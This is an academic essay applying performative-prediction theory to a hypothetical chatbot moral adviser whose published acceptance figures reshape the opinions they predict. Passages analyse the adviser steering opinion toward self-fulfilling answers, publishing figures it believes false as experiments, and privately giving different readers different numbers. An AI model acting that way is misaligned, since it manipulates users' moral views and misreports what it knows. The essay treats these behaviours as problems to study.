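Morgenstern thought that publishing an economic forecast with authority would inevitably make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that a published forecast could still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani compared private predictions, which don't affect the outcome, with public ones, and asked when a public prediction could be correct. They were thinking of market prices, and Simon of elections, in which a poll may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog.

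Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a drawing of a square. The published figure p runs along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and the resulting share m(p) runs up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response rule m is a curve from the left edge to the right edge, and anyone who draws it without lifting the pencil or leaving the square has to touch the diagonal. In symbols, m(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If m is continuous (it never jumps), the difference must equal 0 for some p, and publishing that figure produces a share equal to it.

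An adviser that publishes verdicts on many practices at once needs a more general result, because a verdict on condolence letters may affect what people think of wedding speeches. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule taking each point of a solid block to a point in the same block leaves at least one point unmoved. Here, each point is a combination of figures the adviser could publish, and an unmoved point is a combination that comes true.

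No real community meets the condition exactly. In a town of 400 people, the share moves in steps of a quarter of a percentage point because people change their minds one at a time. But if the steps closely follow a continuous curve, the forecast where the curve meets the diagonal will miss the true share by less than one person, which is too small an error to count as a failure.

Proving that a correct figure exists does not tell the forecaster what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response rule, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never find this out. Even in theory, continuity does not always help. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in otherwise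 well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. The pencil line in the drawing can also touch the diagonal more than once, in which case there are several correct forecasts.

### Three answers that would each come true

Suppose that people in another community like to agree with the majority, and that the share who accept chatbot letters after reading the figure p is

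$$m(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

If the adviser publishes 0.3, about 22 per cent accept the practice, and if it publishes 0.7, about 78 per cent do. Readers go further than the figure in whichever direction the majority lies. To find the self-consistent answers, set m(p) equal to p:

$$3p^2 - 2p^3 = p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\,(2p-1)(p-1) = 0.$$

The solutions are 0, 0.5 and 1. An adviser that published any of them would be exactly right. Here is what happens if the adviser starts near 0.5 and retrains on each new survey.

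| Round | Starting at 0.45 | Starting at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.336 | 0.664 |
| 5 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| 7 | 0.017 | 0.983 |

The response rule has a slope of 1.5 near 0.5, so each round of retraining increases the distance from 0.5 by about 50%. The guarantee that retraining converges to a single answer requires a slope below 1 for this loss, so it doesn't apply here. The curve is almost flat near 0 and 1, and retraining settles quickly there. An adviser that started at 0.501 would be more than 0.05 away from 0.5 after ten rounds, and it too would end at 1.

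The first guess may itself depend on chance. Suppose exactly half the community accepts the letters before the adviser publishes anything, and the adviser polls 400 people to choose its opening figure. Sampling error will typically make that figure two or three points too high or too low. Within a dozen or so rounds, nearly everybody accepts the practice or nearly everybody rejects it, depending on who happened to answer the first poll.

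Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers". In his model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one isn't. The forecaster doesn't need to know where opinion was heading, because the forecast gives everyone the same expectation to follow. A record of accurate forecasts in such a community is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster understands it. It is even poorer evidence about the letters, because two identical towns could have advisers that started at 0.45 and 0.55 and finished with opposite verdicts and equally good records. A realist will say that at least one of those verdicts is mistaken.

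The adviser's score does not single out one of the three answers. If the penalty is the squared gap between figure and share, all three get a perfect score. If the adviser is scored on individual people picked at random, its performative risk is 0.25 at the middle answer, 0.5, and 0 at each end. This rules out the middle answer, but only because a divided community is hard to predict, and it leaves universal rejection and universal acceptance tied.

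This kind of score usually leads away from self-consistent answers. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who cannot influence events gets the best expected score only by reporting its real probabilities, as with squared error. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring prediction is almost surely not self-consistent when the forecaster has influence. The ends of the S-shaped curve are exceptions because they leave no error to reduce. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider an oracle AI, a system whose predictions can affect the world. They show that a training method can lead the system to self-consistent predictions if the method ignores the part of the training signal that passes through the system's own influence. This would stop the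 adviser from steering on purpose, but the adviser would still have to end at one of the three answers.

### A community in which no figure comes true

Suppose that readers dislike going along with the crowd. If the adviser publishes a figure below 0.5, 80 per cent of them accept chatbot letters, and if it publishes 0.5 or more, only 20 per cent do. An adviser that starts at 0.2 will alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, as it did with the readers whose response was m(p) = 1 − p. With those readers, 0.5 would have come true if the adviser had published it, but here every figure misses the actual share by at least 30 percentage points.

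The response jumps at 0.5, so the 1954 argument doesn't apply. Jumps are common where people act on a cutoff. Perdomo mentions that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold. A newspaper could create a jump in moral opinion by reporting only whether "most people" accept a practice.

If readers' cutoffs were spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.55, the share who accept would fall steeply but continuously over that range, and a prediction of 0.5 would come true. Retraining would still fail to find it. An adviser that started at 0.51 and published each observed share as its next prediction would see acceptance of 44 per cent, then 80, then 20, then 80 again. A better method is to publish 0.2 and 0.8, see that the first is too low and the second too high, and try the midpoint.

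Real audiences probably contain both conformists and contrarians. Voters sometimes move towards the party that leads in the polls and sometimes towards the one that trails. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute moves towards the leader to quick, rule-of-thumb thinking and moves towards the trailing party to concerns about fairness. They note that published findings differ on how strong the two effects are. An adviser therefore can't assume that readers who follow it on etiquette will also follow it on, say, inheritance, where many may sympathise with the losing side.

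### Calibration when the public reads the forecast

A forecaster could aim only to be calibrated over a long series of forecasts, since requiring each figure to come true may be too demanding.

Statisticians have asked whether a Bayesian forecaster can count on this. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, describes a theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid about a coherent forecaster, who starts with a probability for every possible run of weather and updates these by the rules of probability. Such a forecaster is certain that it will turn out to be calibrated. Dawid doubted that any starting probabilities could make this come true whatever the weather did, and Oakes needed only a page to prove that none can. He imagined that nature responds to the forecast x by making it rain with probability

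$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x + \tfrac12 & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12, \\ 1 - x & \text{if } x > \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

It then rains on 80 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent and on 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 70 per cent. No forecast matches the rate of rain it produces.

The contrarian community behaves nearly like this, though weather doesn't. A Bayesian adviser whose starting beliefs ruled out such readers could keep expecting its errors to even out, no matter how many surveys showed otherwise. Dawid noted that a coherent forecaster also can't adjust its later forecasts to make up for earlier miscalibration.

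The adviser has one advantage over Oakes's forecaster. In Oakes's proof, Nature responds to what the forecaster believes, but the adviser's readers can respond only to what it publishes. The adviser can therefore believe, correctly, that 80 per cent will accept the letters if it publishes 0.2 and that 20 per cent will if it publishes 0.8. Its only difficulty is finding a single figure that will be accurate once published.

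Random forecasts seem to offer a solution. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who can randomize can get arbitrarily close to calibration on any sequence of events, while one who can't will do badly on some sequence. In their setting, nature picks the sequence at the start. Later work often lets nature adapt, but Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, state the usual restriction that nature sees everything the forecaster does except the randomization.

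The adviser publishes the result of the draw, so its readers see it. Suppose it tosses a coin each week to decide whether to publish 0.2 or 0.8. Over a year, the published figures and the actual shares both average about 0.5, but each week's figure is wrong by 60 percentage points. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, call forecasts "leaky" if people learn them before acting. They show that nobody can guarantee ordinary calibration with leaky forecasts, because people can make the event happen if the forecast is below 50 per cent and prevent it otherwise.

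Foster and Hart can guarantee a weaker property called smooth calibration, which pools nearby forecasts before comparing them with events. If people defy every forecast, a forecaster can achieve this by announcing 50.01 per cent on odd days and 49.99 on even days, because all the forecasts are near 50 and the event happens on half the days. They also show that when people's reactions are continuous, self-consistent answers exist and a forecaster with this guarantee must spend most of its time near them.

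For the contrarian community, though, smooth calibration makes the adviser look better than it is. Acceptance would swing between 80 and 20 per cent each time the adviser published, while its pooled record showed an accurate forecast of 50. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can have such a record and still predict badly. In one example, the chance of an event is p + 0.01 when the published forecast p is 0.5 or lower, and p − 0.01 when it is higher. A forecaster that mixes 0.5 with a figure just above it passes every test that varies continuously with the forecast. Yet its mean squared error is about 0.25, which is roughly the worst possible. Publishing 0 or 1 would have reduced the error to 0.01.

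The adviser could also hide the result of the random draw. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* presents a method that randomizes only between two neighbouring forecasts, so only the last digit has to be hidden. But if the adviser published a rounded figure, readers would react to that figure, and their response to it would have a jump too.

Randomizing would work if the adviser spoke to each reader separately, as a chatbot does. It could tell a randomly chosen half of the community that acceptance is 49 per cent and tell the rest that it is 51. In one half, 80 per cent of people would accept the letters, and in the other, 20 per cent would. Overall acceptance would then be 50 per cent, within one percentage point of what everyone was told. This depends on readers not comparing their figures. It also means that the adviser makes its figures accurate by randomly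 dividing people into a group that mostly accepts the letters and a group that mostly doesn't.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Even if the adviser perfectly knows the response rule of the community that likes to agree, publishing 0 would make 0 correct and publishing 1 would make 1 correct. Philosophers have long argued about whether evidence can favour one of two beliefs when each would be true if someone held it.

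William James thought that in some of these cases a person may believe what she wishes, because "faith in a fact can help create the fact". His lecture *The Will to Believe* gives the example of friendship. Someone who assumes that a new acquaintance likes her will be warm, and her warmth may make the acquaintance like her. If she waits for proof first, she may never get any.

David Velleman finds the same structure in ordinary decisions. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that Velleman takes an intention to be a belief that one will do something as a result of having that very belief. A woman deciding on lunch could correctly affirm that she will have soup or that she will have a sandwich, even though the two are incompatible, because she will be right whichever she affirms. Velleman calls this "epistemic license", according to *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs and Doxastic Voluntarism in contemporary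 epistemology*. Her evidence is neutral before she forms the belief, so she may decide what to believe for practical reasons, such as a liking for soup.

One may object that the evidence comes too late. The adviser has an excellent reason to expect universal acceptance once it has published 1, but it had no such reason when it chose the figure, and a belief seems to need support at the time someone forms it. Velleman answers by separating two possible aims of belief. The first is to believe something true, which a self-fulfilling belief achieves. The second is to believe something because it is true, which a self-fulfilling belief does not achieve, since it becomes true only afterwards. If the first aim is the right one, the woman has done nothing wrong. I expect few people would quarrel with her about lunch, but someone who asks whether a chatbot may write to a widow usually wants an answer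 based on the reasons for and against, not one that becomes popular when the adviser gives it.

Another reply, that evidence does favour one answer, holds only for an observer. Someone who saw the adviser publish 0.45 and knew that it would retrain could confidently predict universal rejection. The adviser can't use this evidence to choose, because it is evidence about what the adviser itself will do. Fernandes, in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, compares three accounts on which a person's evidence while she deliberates does not determine her decision. Two of them, including Velleman's, treat the decision itself as a belief. The adviser doesn't need this disputed claim, because publishing is plainly an act, and the adviser may weigh the act's consequences without claiming that they are evidence for the figure.

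The problem is harder for those who think that accuracy is the fundamental good of belief, and that norms of belief hold because following them promotes accuracy. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, defend this view against a challenge from Hilary Greaves and others. In one of Greaves's cases, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence, x, that he will succeed. Every level of confidence therefore matches the chance it creates. His expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is lowest, at zero, if he is certain of either success or failure. An adviser whose community deferred to it completely, with m(p) = p, would be in the same position as Bob.

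In another of her cases, Emily can plainly see a child in front of her, and ten other children will each come out to play with a chance of 1 − x/2, where x is her confidence that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of coming out, and her total expected error is 2.5. If she is certain that the first child isn't there, all ten will come out, so she is wrong about one child but can be right about the other ten, for a total error of 1. To minimise her error, Emily would have to deny what she can plainly see, much as the adviser had to publish 0 when 20 per cent of its readers accepted the letters.

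Konek and Levinstein reply that we should judge the act of adopting a belief by its results, but the belief itself by how well it fits the world as it is. On this view, Emily gets no credit for accuracy she gains by changing what the other children do. This seems right about Emily, and it gives a principled reason for banning the adviser from steering. But it gives no reason to prefer 0 or 1, because each fits the community that would exist if the adviser had published it.

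### What could settle the choice

The adviser therefore needs a rule for choosing among correct answers, and the rule must appeal to something other than accuracy. The adviser could begin from what people thought before they heard any advice and then retrain. This would follow the community's own leaning, but with the S-shaped response it would turn a majority of 51 per cent into unanimity, giving little weight to the views of the other 49 per cent. Publishing 0.5 would not be neutral, since half the community would then accept the letters and a small error would push opinion towards one end. Silence has less effect, but a chatbot can't keep silent without refusing to answer people who ask.

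Sometimes it doesn't matter which answer the rule selects. If everyone must drive on the same side of the road and neither side is safer, a coin toss can settle it, and a person choosing between two equally good careers may commit to either. The choice matters for condolence letters because the outcomes affect people differently. If everybody uses chatbots to write them, the letters may comfort few people. A letter may comfort more if nobody uses chatbots, but then people who write badly may send nothing.

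For a realist, comparing these outcomes is part of the inquiry the adviser should have been conducting all along. Someone who thinks acceptance makes the practice acceptable can't say one of the two verdicts is truer, since each would be true in the community it produced. She could still ask which verdict fits better with attitudes that the adviser's figure doesn't change, such as the community's views on deceiving the bereaved. To use that test, the adviser would have to know which attitudes those are.

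In the contrarian community, any figure the adviser publishes will be wrong, so it must either knowingly publish a wrong figure or publish something else. It could honestly report that acceptance depends on what people hear about acceptance, and describe how. Readers might react to that report too, and the adviser would have to find out how.

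## Learning the rule by which the target responds

In the contrarian community, no figure the adviser publishes will come true, but the way readers react to the figures stays the same. In the community where m(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, acceptance also changes with each new figure while the formula stays the same. An adviser could therefore try to learn the response rule itself, much as a physicist learns how lead's melting point depends on pressure.

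This is the strongest argument that standard methods are enough for moral learners. If the surveys are exact and the adviser knows that the rule is a straight line, it needs only two trials. It publishes 0.2 and finds 30 per cent acceptance, then publishes 0.6 and finds 50 per cent. The slope is (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.5, and extending the line back to p = 0 gives 0.2. The adviser can now calculate the acceptance that would follow any figure, including those it has never published. It can therefore work out that 0.4 would come true and that 0 would have the lowest performative risk. It could also do all its retraining in simulation, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out.

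Ordinary retraining makes no use of this, because each round uses only the latest survey. The first two surveys, 30 per cent after publishing 0.2 and 35 per cent after publishing 0.3, already determine the line. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) describes retraining as an algorithm that only "exploits" and never "explores".

Survey noise will typically put the adviser's estimate of the slope off by about 0.08 if it polls 400 readers in each trial. If the trials were closer together, at 0.2 and 0.3, the typical error would be four times as large, and the adviser could easily confuse readers who partly defer to it with readers who ignore it. The adviser may also be wrong about the shape of the rule. In the community that likes to agree with the majority, figures of 0.2 and 0.6 produce acceptance of about 10 and 65 per cent, and a straight line through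 those points predicts 106 per cent acceptance at 0.9. Larger polls and more trials solve both problems.

More data may not help if other assumptions fail. The adviser must be free to vary its figure, the rule must stay the same while the adviser is learning it, readers must respond only to the latest figure, and a trial must not change the community permanently.

### An adviser that never varies its figure

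Suppose the adviser begins at 0.4, finds 40 per cent acceptance and keeps publishing 0.4. At least three response rules fit everything it will ever observe.

| Response rule | What readers do | Acceptance at 0.4 | Acceptance at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m(p) = 0.4 | Ignore the adviser | 40% | 40% |
| m(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p | Partly defer to it | 40% | 50% |
| m(p) = 0.8 − p | React against it | 40% | 20% |

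One good survey after publishing 0.6 would show which rule is right. But 0.6 is wrong under all three rules, so the adviser would have to tell people something it believed to be false, and some of them might change their minds about how to treat the bereaved. A physicist who raises the pressure in an experiment doesn't have to justify misleading people.

The adviser might show 0.6 only to a small random sample. That works if each reader responds only to the figure she sees, but people also take their views from their neighbours, and a few readers surrounded by people who saw 0.4 may change their views less than a whole town shown 0.6 would. Alternatively, the adviser could use sampling error. Its figure varies slightly each time it retrains on a poll of 400 people, and after a hundred rounds it could typically estimate the slope from that variation to within about 0.1. With weekly polls this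 would take about two years, and the rule would have to stay the same throughout.

### Readers who learn and remember

The rule may well change in that time. Readers who discover that the adviser published 0.6 as an experiment have a reason to trust it less. If their deference halves, the rule becomes 0.2 + 0.25p, and an adviser that goes back to 0.4 will get 30 per cent acceptance instead of the 40 it expected. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, see this as a general weakness of improving a policy on past data. The method works well in a fixed environment, but an environment that contains other learners changes as they learn.

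Readers' deference may depend in a regular way on the adviser's record. The adviser could then learn a fixed rule with two inputs, the record and the new figure. A larger rule could cover any further complication, because there is always some function, however intricate, from the adviser's whole history to the community's response. But the adviser has only one history, which keeps growing, so it never sees the same input to that function twice. It can learn from the past only if different histories lead to similar responses, for instance because readers gradually forget.

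Brown and colleagues studied communities with this kind of memory. They replace the response rule with a transition map,

$$d_t = \text{Tr}(d_{t-1}; \theta_t),$$

in which the new distribution of data depends on the previous distribution as well as on the model just published. In one of their examples, people move only part of the way towards their eventual response in each round:

$$d_t = (1-\delta)\,d_{t-1} + \delta\, D(\theta_t).$$

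Let δ be one half, and suppose the adviser has published 0.2 for so long that acceptance has settled at 30 per cent. It now publishes 0.6 and surveys its readers after one round, when acceptance has reached 40 per cent on its way to 50. If the adviser took 40 per cent for the final response, it would calculate a slope of 0.25 and conclude that a published figure of one third would prove accurate. Publishing one third would in fact make acceptance settle at about 37 per cent. If the adviser had waited five rounds before the survey, it would have found 49 per cent and got the rule almost right. Retraining still reaches 0.4, but each round closes only a quarter of the remaining distance instead of half.

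Waiting also helps when news of a model spreads slowly. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, one group reacts to the current model, the next group to the model before it, and so on. These groups could be the adviser's own readers, then the relatives they talk to, then the relatives' friends. Brown and colleagues analyse a patient version of retraining, which keeps publishing the same model until the data have nearly settled. They prove that both ordinary and patient retraining converge under suitable limits on the feedback. Their bound on the total number of rounds is lower for ordinary retraining, though the patient version may retrain less often.

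Memory does make retraining more fragile. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is a single number, the loss is squared error, and

$$d_t = 1 + \varepsilon d_{t-1} + \varepsilon \theta_t.$$

Retraining sets θ<sub>t</sub> equal to d<sub>t−1</sub>, so the two terms reinforce each other and retraining converges only if ε is below ½. At ε = 0.6, each change in the model is 20 per cent larger than the last. Without the term for the previous outcome, retraining would converge for any ε below 1.

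### Trials with permanent effects

Brown and colleagues assume that the influence of the past fades, so a community that keeps hearing the same figure ends up with the same response wherever it started. But some changes are permanent. Suppose m(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p holds only until acceptance first reaches 50 per cent. Families then lose the habit of writing their own letters, and the rule permanently becomes m(p) = 0.5 + 0.5p.

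The trials at 0.2 and 0.6 still produce 30 and 50 per cent, and the adviser correctly infers the old rule. But the second trial also changes the rule, so when the adviser publishes 0.4, acceptance is 70 per cent. Retraining then moves the published figure to 0.7, 0.85 and on towards 1.

Trials at 0.2 and 0.5 would have done no harm, and their results, 30 and 45 per cent, would have determined the same line. But those two surveys would have given the adviser no reason to avoid trying 0.6. It could find one only from another source, such as a community that had already crossed the threshold, or an understanding of why people write their own letters. Once the adviser has crossed the threshold, it can learn the new rule as easily as the old one, and if it settles at 1 its figures will be perfectly accurate.

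### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Ordinary regret may be no better than accuracy at revealing such a mistake. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that it makes the wrong comparison when losses depend on the learner's earlier actions.

Let f<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>) be the loss in round t, which may depend on every action so far. The learner's actual actions are X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> and so on, and y is a fixed alternative. Over T rounds, ordinary regret is

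$$\max_{y}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_t) - f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_{t-1},\,y)\Big],$$

and policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_t)\Big] - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\ldots,y).$$

Ordinary regret replaces only the current action. It compares the learner with someone who plays y while the environment keeps reacting to the learner's actual actions, which is impossible. Policy regret compares the learner with the history that would have followed if it had played y from the start. The two are equal if earlier actions don't affect how the environment responds, and *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) finds that ordinary regret has a natural meaning only in that case.

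A learner can have low ordinary regret and still perform very badly. Suppose an action gives every option a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that keeps taking this action suffers nearly the largest possible loss, but its ordinary regret hardly grows, because in each round no other choice would have reduced the loss in that same round. Arora and colleagues comment that it is merely learning "how to make its competitors look bad".

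They also prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. Their proof uses an environment in which the first move has permanent effects. Suppose the adviser must approve or condemn chatbot letters in the first week, and decides by tossing a coin. One of the two verdicts would offend readers so much that they would ignore the adviser from then on, but the adviser doesn't know which. The loss is 0 in the first week. In every later week it is 1 if the adviser began with the offensive verdict and 0 if it didn't. Over 1,000 weeks the adviser's expected loss is about 500, while beginning with the other verdict would have led to no loss. Its policy regret is therefore about 500 and grows in proportion to time. Its ordinary regret is zero, because once readers are ignoring the adviser, changing this week's verdict makes no difference. Better learning wouldn't have helped,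 since the adviser made the mistake before it had any evidence.

Other environments defeat particular algorithms. EXP3, a popular method, gives each option a probability and adjusts these probabilities after each loss. Arora and colleagues imagine an environment that repeats EXP3's calculations and sets each option's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. EXP3 ends up choosing evenly among the options and incurring a loss in every round, whereas the average loss from sticking to any one option would shrink towards zero. Readers who resist whatever an adviser seems most inclined to recommend would treat the adviser in much the same way.

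A learner can keep policy regret low if the environment has a short memory, so that each loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora and colleagues take a standard algorithm, make it repeat each action for a block of τ rounds, and report only the average loss back to it. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), and τ is larger than m, its policy regret is at most

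$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The algorithm now makes one decision per block, and each decision counts τ times, which gives the first term. The second term allows for the first m rounds of each block, when the environment may still be reacting to the previous block. The last term covers an unfinished block at the end. With longer blocks, fewer rounds are affected by the previous block, but the algorithm has fewer decisions to learn from. If the algorithm's ordinary regret grows like the square root of T, the best block length gives policy regret that grows like T<sup>2/3</sup>, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

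The method works because the effects of the learner's past actions on the environment wear off. Arora and colleagues compare this with a result by Ryabko and Hutter, who showed that a learner can eventually learn environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes. An adviser can safely experiment if readers forget a bad verdict within a few weeks, but not if they leave for good.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* covers communities whose response may depend on the entire history, but its standard of success is closer to ordinary regret. Under that standard, a sequence of models is stable if no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence actually produced, so the adviser that lost its readers in the first week would count as stable.

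Policy regret is a better standard for a moral learner, but how good it is depends on the loss it adds up. Suppose the loss is the squared gap between the published figure and the share who accept. After some weeks of high loss, the adviser that pushed its community over the threshold and settled at 1 would have almost none, much like an adviser that published 0.4 throughout. If crossing the threshold was a mistake, the loss has to include whatever was better about the old situation, which can't be learned from the response rule alone.

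### Keeping the truth among the hypotheses

The adviser had no evidence before its first verdict, but it might have had some expectations. A Bayesian learner can build these into its starting probabilities and avoid an opening that it already has reason to think offensive. Its hypotheses can also describe readers who forget, thresholds that work in one direction and other learners. If h is the history so far, the learner predicts the next observation e after an action a by averaging over its hypotheses ν:

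$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, \nu(e \mid h, a).$$

Here w(ν | h) is the probability that the learner gives to ν after seeing h. The learner must give the true environment a positive probability at the start, a condition that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993 and called a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues emphasise that the learner's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even if the environment keeps changing. Its total prediction loss is limited by the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the true environment's starting probability, so the limit for a true hypothesis that starts at one in a million is only about twice the limit for one that starts at one in a thousand.

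The guarantee covers only the consequences of what the learner actually does. Suppose the adviser gives a probability of one third to each rule in the table above. Its beliefs contain a grain of truth if one of the rules is right. But if the adviser always publishes 0.4, the probabilities will stay at one third. It will predict acceptance at 0.4 perfectly but never find out what would happen at 0.6.

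Thompson sampling can make a Bayesian learner explore. The learner draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that a learner that simply maximises its expected reward may fail to become optimal when its hypotheses are very general, while Thompson sampling succeeds. But "optimal" here means doing as well as possible from the learner's present position, so an adviser that has permanently driven away its readers can still become optimal by doing as well as possible without them.

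A grain of truth is difficult to secure when the environment contains other learners. Two advisers who write for the same public might each have a list of strategies that the other could follow. If the first works out its own best strategy and that strategy isn't on the second adviser's list, the second may have no grain of truth. Adding it to the list changes the second adviser's beliefs and perhaps its best strategy, which may now be missing from the first adviser's list. The advisers can escape this loop only if their lists already contain the strategies that would be best for someone who believed those lists.

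A short list of strategies can meet this condition. Wyeth and colleagues describe Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always does better in a single round by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Every strategy on the list cooperates until a set date or until someone else defects, and then defects for ever. A player who expects the other to stop cooperating at a certain time does best to stop just before, and that strategy is on the list too. But the players must already know the game and rule out every other way of playing it. They cannot avoid this by listing every possible strategy, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each of them a positive probability.

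AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers roughly every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. But no computer program can carry out AIXI's own reasoning, so the environments it considers don't include one that contains a second AIXI. AIXI therefore has no guarantee of learning to predict another agent like itself.

### Reflective oracles

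Two programs that predict each other by running each other's code will never finish. Even if a program could look up a correct prediction of its own output, it could then output the opposite. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution to both problems in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Their oracle is a hypothetical device that programs can query to check whether the probability that a given program prints 1 is greater than p. The given program may use the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. By trying successive values of p, a program can find the probability to any precision.

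A program can ask an oracle whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the probability is exactly one half, and in that case a random answer is allowed. Tossing a separate coin for each reader would likewise bring the contrarian community to 50 per cent acceptance, and a chatbot could do the same by giving different readers different figures.

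If the program instead prints 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no, either answer would be correct, and a fair coin would also be allowed. Similarly, predictions of 0, 0.5 and 1 would all come true in the community that likes to agree. A reflective oracle makes everyone's beliefs consistent by settling on one of the available possibilities, but its definition does not favour a morally better one.

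Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used these oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) to build a class of environments that includes worlds with other, equally powerful Bayesian agents. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say the earlier paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and they supply a solution. Their class contains every computable strategy and also the best strategies for Bayesian players whose beliefs range over the class. If such players know the game and repeat it forever, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. Players who don't know the game can also approach an equilibrium by using Thompson sampling.

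Earlier theorems by John Nachbar seemed to rule this out. He showed that no class of strategies can meet four plausible conditions at once in a broad range of games. One condition is that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the randomising one had a reasonable chance of taking. Wyeth and colleagues' class doesn't meet this condition for some of its randomising strategies, which matters in games where a predictable player loses.

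Nobody could run these strategies exactly. They are limit-computable, meaning a program could produce better and better approximations but could never compute how close they were. All the players must also share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for humans, though they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture. An adviser with readers in many cultures could not rely on that justification.

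### Learners that predict themselves

AIXI's hypotheses describe the environment but not AIXI's own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues include the agent in its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates both the agent's observations and its actions, so the agent has to learn what it will do as well as what the world will do. Wyeth and colleagues think people are in a similar position, because we make plans without knowing which strategy we will eventually follow.

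Self-prediction is useful when there are other agents of the same kind. Meulemans and colleagues mention AI systems built from the same base model. If one model advises a hundred towns, the figure it is about to publish in one of them is evidence about what it will publish in the rest. The figures published elsewhere could affect the response in each town, since people may be more impressed by a figure of 0.6 if their relatives in other towns have heard it too.

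Meulemans and colleagues construct a "reflective universal inductor" to keep such predictions from becoming circular. It is a predictor that averages over programs that can themselves consult the predictor. They prove that one exists, but it may not be the only one. All agents that use it must start with the same prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles avoid both restrictions, but they assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish.

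An agent that predicts its own actions must not become certain of them, because it works out the response to each action as a conditional probability, which is undefined if the action has probability zero. An adviser that was certain it would publish 0.4 could not calculate what would happen if it published 0.6. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", so that every action keeps a positive probability.

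Conditional probabilities can also give the wrong response rule. Suppose 70 per cent of people in tolerant towns and 30 per cent in strict towns accept chatbot letters, whatever the adviser publishes. Suppose the adviser also believes that advisers like itself tend to publish high figures in tolerant towns. Before surveying anyone, it will take its own high figure as evidence that the town is tolerant. It will therefore expect more acceptance after publishing 0.7 than after 0.3, although the figure has no effect on acceptance.

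Causal decision theory would avoid this mistake because it treats a choice as an intervention and counts only its effects. Meulemans and colleagues prefer evidential decision theory, which also counts what a choice indicates about the world. They point out that it lets similar agents cooperate, for instance when two identical copies play the prisoner's dilemma, and that it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. Those are good reasons for an adviser to use it when predicting its copies. To find out whether it is changing people's minds, the adviser needs to isolate the effect of its figures on them, and the most direct way is to choose some of those figures at random.

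## How far AI systems move people's moral judgments

Psychologists have begun to randomly assign people to different chatbots and measure the effect on their moral judgments. In several experiments, a short exchange changed people's answers, and some of the change remained two weeks later.

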